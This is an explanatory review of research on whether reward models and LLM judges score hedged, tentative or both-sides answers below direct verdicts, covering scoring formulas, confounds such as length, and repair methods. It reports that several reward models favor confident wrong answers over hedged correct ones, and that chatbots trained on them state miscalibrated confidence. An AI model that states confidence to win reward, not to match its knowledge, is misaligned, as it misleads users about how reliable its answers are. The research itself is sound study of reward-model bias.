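# Do reward models prefer hedged and both-sides answers to direct verdicts?

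## What reward models score and what counts as hedging

A reward model is a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to answers people would be more likely to pick. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high scores. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects a chatbot's usefulness and its manner, including how readily it commits to a view. A chatbot asked whether an act was wrong may say that it was, that it probably was, or that people disagree.

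One explanation for the more reserved replies is that reward models score them above direct verdicts, and that training then pushes the chatbot toward them. Researchers can test this by having a reward model score a hedged and a direct answer to the same question, then subtracting one score from the other. Another explanation is that developers may want the reserve. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One of them is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". A chatbot with that training would give balanced answers on those subjects even if human raters did not prefer them.

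### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on a large set of comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that these choices usually mix several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which developers spell out in guidelines and crowdworkers then interpret. The reward model receives only the two texts and the choice, without the reasoning behind it.

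To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 0.4 more than B, the model predicts that raters would choose A about 60% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^−0.4) is about 0.60. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

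Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. For each pair of answers in the data, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.51 if the chosen answer scores 0.4 higher than the other, and about 0.91 if it scores 0.4 lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Any feature of the text that helps predict raters' choices can reduce it, so a reward model can learn to prefer caveats or exclamation marks even if the guidelines don't mention them.

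Reward models score on very different scales, so the same gap can mean different things. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, scored 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice with an open reward model built on Llama 3.1. The sound answer led by 37 points on average. They then trained the same model further on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labeled as better. The average lead on the advice pairs shrank to about 3 points, but the model still ranked the sound answer higher in about 90% of them. A gap of 0.4 would be negligible on the original scale and more noticeable on the new one. It is safer to compare reward models by the share of pairs in which the hedged answer wins, or by the score gap divided by the typical spread of scores, than by raw points.

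In the second half of RLHF, the chatbot, or policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the aim as training the language model to maximize the learned reward. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Even so, repeatedly rewarding the same small advantage can turn a 60–40 preference into something close to a rule. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization. According to Christian and colleagues, such methods capture equivalent preferences from the data, so leaving out the reward model would not by itself remove a bias that came from the raters.

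### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as scorers. These LLM judges follow a written instruction and have had no special training on comparisons. The two common formats are pointwise judging, where the model grades one answer, and pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two.

A pointwise judge with a five-point scale will often give both the hedged answer and the direct one a 4, which hides a slight preference. A pairwise judge has to choose between them, so slight preferences show up, but one choice does not show how strong the preference was. The order of the two answers can also influence the choice, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders. Reward models are trained on pairs, but in use they score each answer alone.

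Scores also depend on the instruction given to the judge. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how rating scales affect automated scoring, compares a bare request for one overall score with a prompt that adds a rubric, under which the model scores several dimensions of quality before giving an overall score. A judge told only to rate "quality" scores caveats according to its training, whereas a rubric may explicitly reward "nuance" or "acknowledging limitations". If the rubric does, a judge that gives a hedged answer a high score is following its instructions, and the score should not be counted as bias.

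### Five things called hedging

Much of the confusion about hedging arises because the word covers at least five kinds of answer, which a reward model might well score differently. These can be illustrated with a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees: did a factory owner do wrong by locking the fire exits during working hours to stop workers from stealing cloth?

| Kind of answer | Example | What becomes of the verdict |
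|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Yes, he did wrong. He put his workers' lives at risk to save some cloth. | Stated in full |
| Tentative wording | I think he probably did wrong. It seems he put his workers' lives at risk to save some cloth. | Stays, with less stated confidence |
| Caveat | Yes, he did wrong. He put his workers' lives at risk to save some cloth, although an inspector who knew about the locks shares the blame. | Stays, with an added claim |
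| Vagueness | Safety at the factory left a good deal to be desired. | Blurred: no act, no culprit |
| Both-sides answer | Locked exits put the workers' lives at risk. Theft threatened the business that paid their wages. People who stress safety condemn him, and people who stress property defend him. | Gone, though the reasons remain |
| Refusal | I can't pass moral judgment on a person's conduct. | Gone, and the reasons with it |

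These five behaviors don't fit on a single scale. A refusal is often firm in tone, and a both-sides answer can consist entirely of confident sentences. Refusal and balance also vary separately in measurements of current chatbots. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how often chatbots declined requests to argue one side of a political issue, and how often they volunteered hedging or counterarguments. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both volunteered hedging or counterarguments in 37% of cases, but GPT-5.5 declined 1% of the requests and Gemini 8%. Grok 4.3 declined most often (10%) and was among the least likely to add hedging or counterarguments (30%). The paper does not rank models by how often they add such material, because it treats this as largely the trainer's stylistic choice.

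Even-handedness is different from presenting both sides in one answer, though the two are easily confused. Anthropic measures it by giving a model a pair of requests, one from each political direction, and comparing the depth, engagement and evidence of the two replies. A chatbot that wrote two equally forceful one-sided essays would score well on this measure, even if neither essay mentioned an opposing view. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, extra training raised a model's even-handedness from 82% to 98%, while the share of its answers with opposing perspectives rose only from 39% to 43%.

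### Which kinds let a researcher hold content fixed

To show that a scorer rewards hedging itself, a researcher needs two answers that make the same claims and differ only in the hedge. How closely a pair of answers can meet this condition varies considerably across the five kinds of hedge.

Tentative wording comes closest to a change in style alone. In the table, the direct and tentative answers both find against the owner and give the same reason, so if a reward model scores them 0.4 apart, the wording must account for the gap. But "probably wrong" is a weaker claim than "wrong", and weaker than the facts justify, so a penalty for tentative wording on a settled question could reflect accuracy as well as style.

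Caveats also leave the verdict unchanged, but they add information, such as the inspector in the example. A scorer might give a higher score for that information rather than for the qualification. A researcher can control for this by using a caveat with almost no content ("although every case is different"), or by mentioning the inspector in both answers, as a plain additional sentence in one and as a qualification in the other.

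A vague answer always claims less than the specific answer it replaces, so the two can be only partly matched on content. Tests of vagueness therefore use a language model to remove detail from the specific answer while keeping its topic and length.

Removing the verdict from an answer removes content, and no rewording can restore it while the answer remains a both-sides answer. If a both-sides answer scores lower than a direct verdict, the reward model may be penalizing balance or the failure to answer the question. If it scores higher, the model may be rewarding balance or the inclusion of two arguments where the direct answer had one. A better comparison gives both answers the same considerations for and against, then adds a final sentence to one of them, "On balance he did wrong." The difference in scores then shows the effect of adding a verdict, which is useful to know but is still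 an effect of content.

The meaning of the gap also depends on the kind of question. On the fire exits, an answer with no verdict leaves out something nearly everyone would regard as correct, whereas on euthanasia people do disagree, so an answer that says so is accurate. A reward model that scored both-sides answers lower on settled questions and higher on contested ones might only be rewarding accuracy, with no preference for either style, and a single average over both kinds of question would hide this.

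The same problem is worse with refusals, because they leave out all of the answer's substance. A reward model that prefers a refusal to a harmful answer is working as intended, so we learn very little about hedging from the comparison.

### Why raw correlations mislead

Counting the hedges in many existing answers and checking whether scores rise with the count would take much less work, but such a correlation is nearly worthless by itself, because hedged answers tend to differ from direct ones in other ways, above all in length.

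In the politeness data of Puri and Prakash, both answers in each pair were sound advice, and the politer one was meant to differ in manner. It was also 29% longer on average (about 139 tokens, or word pieces, against 107) and contained 37% more hedge words (6.1 against 4.4). An exclamation mark appeared in 41% of the politer answers and in none of the plainer ones. Puri and Prakash also noticed that the politer answers tended to be less specific and to leave out causes that the plainer ones named. The politer answers contained more hedges mainly because they were longer, since they had about 4.4 hedges per hundred tokens and the plainer ones had about 4.1.

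Before any further training, the reward model's scores on preference pairs also rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.34. On the 799 advice pairs, the correlation between the score gap and the difference in hedge words was only 0.07.

Comparing averages can make a reward model that penalizes hedging appear to reward it, if the hedged answers are also longer. For example, a hypothetical reward model adds 0.01 for every token and subtracts 0.1 for every hedge word. In the average pair from the politeness data, the politer answer has 31 more tokens and 1.6 more hedge words. The extra tokens add 0.31 and the extra hedge words subtract 0.16, so the politer answer scores 0.15 higher.

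Training can also turn such a coincidence into a real sensitivity. After training on the 1,000 politeness pairs, the correlation between the score gap and the difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The labels rewarded politeness, and the polite answers used hedge words more often. These figures don't show whether the new model responds to the hedges themselves or to something that occurs with them. Only pairs with matched content could settle that.

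### How researchers measure hedging

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count expressions from a word list, such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "I think", either per answer or, better, per hundred words. This is easy to run and repeat, but it counts some words that aren't hedges, such as "may" in "You may leave the building", which grants permission. More seriously, it misses hedging that uses none of the listed words. The count is three for the tentative answer about the factory and zero for the other four. Adding "although" would catch the caveat but would also count many sentences that qualify nothing important, and the both-sides answer and the refusal would still score zero.

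The alternative is a judge with a rubric. The most widely used rubric for political answers comes from Anthropic's 2025 evaluation, which calls the measure "opposing perspectives". *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, prints a 1-to-5 version in full. This version defines hedging as including opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. An answer scores 1 if it argues clearly with none of these, 3 if it has several caveats or briefly mentions other views but keeps its core position clear, and 5 if it has so many of them that the reader can hardly find a position. Refusal is scored on a separate 1-to-5 scale, where caveats and warnings do not count as refusal.

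The rubric detects both-sides answers that the word list misses. But it combines tentative wording, caveats and balance into one score, so a 3 may mean several small reservations or one brief mention of the opposing side, and the average score alone doesn't show which of them a scorer rewarded. The rubric also has no clear grade for vagueness. The sentence about safety leaving a good deal to be desired could get a low grade because it has no counterargument or caveat, or a high one because it has no discernible position. Finally, the rubric uses the phrase "the position being argued" because it was written for users who ask for one side, whereas a user who asks an open moral question has assigned no position.

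Judges disagree over such cases. Anthropic compared grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 across the chatbots under test, and found correlations of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one source of disagreement on even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply was only that the issue is complex and people have different views, while Claude failed the pair for lack of substance.

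The Meta researchers also tested how easily judges change their hedging grades. Averaged across all the judging tasks in the study, 2–9% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, when the prompt was simply repeated or trivially altered. But when the challenger claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, judges reversed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and moved 32% of their 1-to-5 grades by two points or more. Averaged over the various kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its yes-or-no hedging verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 13%. The repetition figures are more relevant to ordinary experiments, where nobody argues with the judge. Still, the reversals suggest that the boundary between hedged and direct is unclear, and the study has no correct labels for these items to check the original or reversed verdicts against.

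A single scale may be the wrong way to measure hedging. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which addresses the related problem of political neutrality, argues that neutrality depends on context and "does not admit a single scalar definition". Its evaluation sorts prompts by type, such as factual questions, requests to argue a position and "should" questions, and then applies different named rules to each type, with examples of passes and failures. The same reasoning applies to hedging. Two paragraphs of opposing views are a defect in a speech that the user asked to argue one side, but they may be just what a user wants when asking whether voting should be compulsory.

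### Which scorers are open to inspection

The reward models used to train the best-known chatbots are not public. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released one, and instead studied ten open-source reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. Most experiments on hedging also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so any conclusion about the private models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is an inference.

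It is not safe to assume that a result from one reward model holds for another. Christian and colleagues used each of ten reward models to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. If open reward models with similar training rank one-word answers so differently, a penalty for "I think" in one of them is weak evidence of the same penalty in another. LLM judges are easier to examine, since anyone with paid access can use a commercial chatbot as a judge. All nine judges in *Jagged Judges* were commercial models of this kind.

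## Hedged factual answers scored by reward models

Factual questions are useful for testing how reward models score hedging, because an answer key shows whether the doubt was warranted. Researchers have run such tests since 2024 and have usually found that hedged answers score lower than confident ones, sometimes by so much that a confident wrong answer outscores a hedged correct one.

### Capital cities

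In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why chatbots so rarely express doubt. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with prompts that asked the models to state how certain they were. Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of the answers, and 47% of those answers were wrong. Weakeners such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 14% of all answers. The pre-RLHF versions of the GPT and LLaMA-2 models used more weakeners than strengtheners. RLHF therefore seemed the most likely cause, so the researchers examined a reward model directly.

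The researchers chose an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates today's chatbots. Every question had the form "What is the capital of X?" The test covered 183 question–answer pairs and 30 templates, phrases that chatbots had often produced in the first experiment. In a separate study, 25 people saw questions about obscure capitals with only the opening of a chatbot's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

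| Wording | Mean reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement ("It's ...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener ("I'm certain it's ...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener ("I'm not sure, maybe it's ...") | −1.86 | 10% |

Answers with weakeners scored 5.9 points below plain statements. Answers with strengtheners, which express no doubt, also scored 3.2 points below plain statements. People relied on plain statements and strengtheners about equally, so the reward model's scores did not simply track how confident an answer sounds. The model may give a short answer a lower score when it has any preamble. If so, doubt accounts for only 2.7 of the 5.9 points, the difference between strengtheners and weakeners.

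It is also unclear whether the responses the model scored included the name of the city. Zhou and colleagues describe the response as "an epistemic marker like 'I think it's'". If the name was missing, the scores compare unfinished sentences.

To find the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues examined four comparison datasets used to train this reward model, including Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" set and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but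 do not similarly favor certainty.

The data show that raters did not prefer strengtheners. The evidence that they were biased against weakeners is less conclusive, because the two texts in a pair differ in content as well as wording. People and chatbots tend to write "I'm not sure" when they know less, so raters may have rejected these answers for being worse, not for their phrasing.

The raters' preference was also much weaker than the reward model's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one kind of text wins 8% or 9% more often than another, their scores differ by about 0.1 to 0.2 points, whereas strengtheners and weakeners were 2.7 points apart in the capital-city test. Much of this discrepancy may come from the length of the texts. A weakener is a small part of a long summary but most of a one-line answer about a capital, so the reward model was applying a slight tendency from its training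 data to texts in which little else varied.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a larger test that also accounted for whether each answer was correct. They retested the OpenAssistant model and added three newer models from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). One of the Skywork models led the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four benchmarks, whose test sets contained about 27,000 items in total: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (18 assorted multiple-choice tasks).

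Each answer had a plain version, such as "The answer is 12", and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". With one correct and one wrong answer to a question, this gives four possible responses. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with some ability at the task should rank them as follows:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

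The reasoning is that expressing doubt makes a correct answer a little less useful and a wrong answer less harmful. A hedged correct answer should still rank above any wrong answer, because it gives the user the right information.

The newer reward models satisfied the first inequality. When they could identify the correct answer, they scored its plain version above its hedged version in 85–100% of pairs, depending on the model and benchmark. They did not satisfy the rest of the ordering. Adding the prefix to the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it over a plain wrong answer, and the average loss across all five models was 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model that led the leaderboard scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one in 26.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

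The reward models violated the last inequality most often. In most cases, they scored a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The table gives each model's results before and after Fein and colleagues' repair.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Same, after repair | Pairs in which the hedged wrong answer beats the plain wrong one (lowest to highest benchmark) | Same, after repair |
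|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 27–39% | 44–49% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 6–63% | 57–80% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 3–24% | 60–70% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 1–10% | 47–76% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2–10% | 50–83% |

Fein and colleagues write that all the models prefer direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. This is true of each model's average. The one exception on an individual benchmark is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer in 63% of pairs.

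The OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had used, lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose. In a related test on school mathematics, it picked the correct solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The four stronger models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

These reward models penalized hedging even on questions they got wrong, so the penalty had little to do with whether they could identify the correct answer. It was somewhat smaller on those questions but still large. The three Skywork models scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 79–100% of those pairs.

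The prefix adds seven words as well as doubt, and Fein and colleagues did not score a version with a strengthener or a neutral opening to separate the two effects. Most of the newer models also give padded answers lower scores. When the researchers expanded correct mathematics solutions from about 170 words to about 480, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. The prefix is much shorter than that padding, but strengtheners also caused a 3.2-point drop in the capital-city test, so some of the 22.6-point drop may come from the preamble itself rather than the doubt.

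### Stated confidence as a number

Using numbers instead of phrases avoids this problem, because "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2" are equally long. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added such a line to the end of each answer in pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. An instruction at the start of the prompt explained the 0-to-10 scale. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. The main comparison used the reward model ArmoRM and a version of the chatbot Tulu 2 trained by Direct Preference Optimization, which can also score answers.

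When two answers were identical except for the stated confidence number, both reward models consistently favored the one with the higher number. This held both for answers that RewardBench marks as better and for those it marks as worse. When Leng and colleagues put a low number on the better answer and a high number on the worse one, the models chose the worse answer far more often than they had without the numbers. Neither length nor content can explain the first result, so it is the cleanest evidence that some reward models respond to stated certainty itself.

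Still, a confidence score of 0 to 3 is an extreme hedge. Adding "Confidence: 1" to an answer nearly retracts it, and many people would reasonably prefer the same answer with a 9. Preferring high scores is clearly a fault only when the answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested for this by adding the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to answers and measuring how well each reward model's preferred label matched the answer's correctness. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the OpenAssistant model. The stronger models therefore had a weak tendency to prefer higher confidence labels when the answer was correct.

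### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they trained the reward model further on four versions of each pair, with a high and a low number on both the chosen and the rejected answer. The model learned to score chosen answers higher when they carried the high number and rejected answers higher when they carried the low one.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward that the chatbot receives. The training program removes the stated confidence, has the reward model score the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. It then applies this formula, where r is the score of the bare answer, m is the running average and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

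adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets 2.8 if the chatbot stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.4 if it stated 0.2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2. The chatbot therefore gains by stating high confidence in its better answers and low confidence in its worse ones. The method treats an above-average score as a sign that the answer is good, so it can be no more reliable than the reward model's judgment of the bare answer.

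Both repairs improved calibration in the chatbots that Leng and colleagues trained. Calibration error is the average gap between a chatbot's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. On a set of common-sense questions, a chatbot built on Llama 3 had an error of 0.22 after training with the original reward model and prompts that asked for confidence. The error was 0.12 with the same prompts and the retrained reward model, and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy was 77% in all three cases. The first two runs differ only in the reward model, so they also show that a preference for confident answers can pass from a reward model to a chatbot.

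Fein and colleagues used a method that needs no further training. It edits the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If hedged answers differ from plain ones mainly along one direction in that space, erasing the position along that direction should stop the hedge from affecting the score.

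To find the direction, they took at least 500 questions from each benchmark and ran plain and hedged versions of the same answers through the reward model. They averaged the internal states of the hedged answers, did the same for the plain answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction p. For any new answer with internal state h, they computed how far h extends along p and subtracted that part:

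h′ = h − (p · h) p

The last layer then scores h′ in place of h. This layer usually multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose its combined weight along p is −2, and a hedged answer extends 3 units along p while its plain version extends 0.5. The difference of 2.5 units lowers the hedged answer's score by 5 points relative to the plain version's before the repair, and has no effect afterwards. Any other differences between the two states still affect the scores.

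On the benchmarks, the repair cut the average loss of accuracy from hedging from 22.6 points to almost nothing. Three models now preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on every benchmark or came within half a point of doing so. The reward models' preference for directness now depended at least partly on whether they could identify the correct answer, as the ideal ordering requires. When they could, they still preferred its plain version, but in 55–77% of pairs rather than nearly all. When they could not, most leaned toward the hedged version.

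The repair left average accuracy unchanged at 70.1% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark that includes chat and safety prompts. It reversed the reward models' choice in 257 comparisons there. When GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in these answers from 1 to 10, the newly preferred answers averaged 3.3 and the previously preferred ones 2.4. The direction therefore captured something about hedging outside the quiz format, although the effect was modest.

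The direction seems to have captured more than hedging. After the repair, one Skywork model's average lead of chosen over rejected answers on RewardBench 2 dropped from 20.2 points to 5.2, and caution alone is unlikely to have accounted for three quarters of the difference between good and bad answers. The model ranked answers about as well as before. In Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment, the reward model also kept most of its rankings while its leads shrank. A developer using the repaired model for training would still have to allow for the smaller leads.

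The method also has limits with other kinds of bias. Removing the directions linked to the labels "low", "medium" and "high" raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen 8B model. In the Skywork Llama model, the same step lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 because it erased useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the tendency to reward agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing the tendency to reward agreement with users who were right, or making some other trade-off.

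Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, object that such methods apply a fixed correction to a bias that someone has to name in advance. Their method learns corrections for seven features, including confidence and hedging as separate features, and then selects the ones that most affect the scores on a new set of answers. It edits the weights of the last layer instead of the internal state, which has nearly the same effect when the score is a simple weighted sum. On a benchmark of superficial biases, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 67% to 74%.

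This result is weak evidence about hedging itself. Liu and colleagues tested the other six features using answers rewritten to increase or reduce each one, but for hedging they relied on existing differences between answers. Their measure may therefore reflect other traits that tend to accompany hedges. Their main tests on trained chatbots measured quality, verbosity and flattery of the user, not hedging.

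### From factual doubt to moral caveats

Reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a factual answer, but the experiments don't show that they also penalize caveats in moral answers. Fein and colleagues note that most of their study is limited to tasks with verifiable answers. The results therefore don't justify concluding that a chatbot's reserve on moral questions must come from something other than reward models, such as the developer's instructions.

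The first difficulty is that the prefix "I'm not entirely sure" expresses only the speaker's uncertainty, while a caveat such as "although an inspector who knew about the locks shares the blame" is a confident claim about the case. A reward model could easily penalize the prefix and reward the caveat. Neither experiment tested caveats, vagueness, both-sides answers or refusals.

The prefix is extreme even for tentative wording. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 8% of participants relied on an answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's", while 44% relied on "I think it's" and 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's". An answer to a moral question is more likely to contain the milder phrases. It is also likely to run to several paragraphs, so the prefix could affect its score much less than that of a hedged answer to a mathematics question, where the prefix makes up seven of the eleven words.

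The ideal ordering also doesn't apply to every moral question, because it requires knowing which answers are correct. It would suit a settled case such as the locked fire exits, but not euthanasia, where a tentative answer may be more accurate than a firm verdict.

The results also varied too much between kinds of factual question to support a prediction about ethics. Averaged over the five reward models, the hedged wrong answer beat the plain one in 8% of pairs on school mathematics and 26% on PlausibleQA. For the AllenAI model alone, the figures were 6% and 63%. The hedging prefix's effect on moral questions therefore has to be measured separately, as does the effect of caution on sensitive requests, where developers may have asked for it.

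## Hedged factual answers scored by LLM judges

Reward models give hedged factual answers lower scores, but unlike LLM judges, they have no instruction that says which quality to score. If the instruction asks only whether an answer is correct, a judge should give "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" the same verdict as "It's Paris".

### Adding doubt to answers already graded

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to look for such failures. They began with 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to search queries and trivia questions, and that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a weakener, drawn from the 20 of each that Zhou and colleagues had found most often in chatbots' answers.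 The researchers checked the new versions by hand and adjusted about 2% of them.

Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and answered yes or no on whether that version was correct. A separate pairwise test used 823 instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect output and had to pick the correct one, with no reference answer and no option to declare a tie. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. All five judges were 2024 model versions.

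The first three columns of figures below cover the 844 correct answers by GPT-4, and the last three cover the pairs.

| Judge | Plain answer accepted | With strengthener | With weakener | Right choice, both plain | Right choice, correct answer hedged | Right choice, wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
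| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Every judge accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged, with drops ranging from 3 to 47 percentage points. Nearly all the changed verdicts went from correct to incorrect. For GPT-4o, hedging changed 19.4% of verdicts on these answers in that direction and 0.4% in the other. The drop was smaller on Bing's correct answers, at 7 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama 3 8B.

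Weakeners also made the judges more likely to reject wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87% when they were hedged, so hedging made this judge more likely to reject an answer whether or not it was correct.

The strengtheners help separate the effect of doubt from that of extra words, which Fein and colleagues' test of reward models could not do. GPT-4o lost 1.5 points with strengtheners and 19 with weakeners, so doubt accounts for most of its penalty for weakeners. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 4.7 points with strengtheners and 5.2 with weakeners, which suggests it mainly penalized the addition of any such phrase.

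GPT-4-turbo accepted fewer hedged correct answers on both question sets, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' description of it as an exception that favored answers with markers of certainty or doubt. Combining the results for the two sets gives the figures in the table above, but the paper's summary lists those figures under incorrect answers. The researchers seem to have swapped the columns for correct and incorrect answers for this judge.

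They also tried two changes to the prompt, warning the judge that markers of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving" and asking it to reason before giving a verdict. Both reduced the effect of the markers, but neither removed it.

### How people graded the same answers

Nine people, three for each version, graded a sample of 100 answers against the reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% for answers with weakeners. GPT-4o's grading accuracy across GPT-4's correct and incorrect answers fell from about 91% to 76% when the answers were hedged. The human sample was small, but it would probably have shown a drop that large.

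People may still care about hedging. In Zhou and colleagues' capital-city study, participants had no reference answer and seldom relied on answers with weakeners. The EMBER graders only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, not say which answer they preferred. A grader can mark a hedged answer correct and still prefer the plain one.

### A penalty that largely vanished

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether the penalty also appears in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer has an assertive and a hedged version in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which received the reference answer along with the question.

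In a pilot with five questions and only 80 items, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik read through the errors and found that some sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, and that the judge could plausibly have misread them.

They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks for problems such as duplicates, unexpected scripts and wrong answers that contained the reference answer. On the full benchmark, the judge graded 99.8% of the items correctly. It accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Of the ten remaining errors, seven came from a question where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon". None of the ten seemed to result from hedging.

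The better templates may not explain the whole change. The final benchmark also had 64 times as many questions as the pilot, and Datta and Baitalik do not report testing the old templates on the new questions. The pilot's penalty amounted to seven answers, so one or two awkward questions could have caused much of it.

The final test was also very easy. The judge had the reference answer and only one sentence to check, so there were few borderline cases in which a hedge could change the verdict. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini can ignore mild hedging when correctness is obvious, but it is weak evidence of how the model would judge answers to harder questions.

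### Breaking a tie and marking a correct answer wrong

The preference for assertive answers persisted in the pairwise test, where the judge saw the reference answer and two candidates, then chose the more correct candidate or declared a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer chosen | Hedged answer chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
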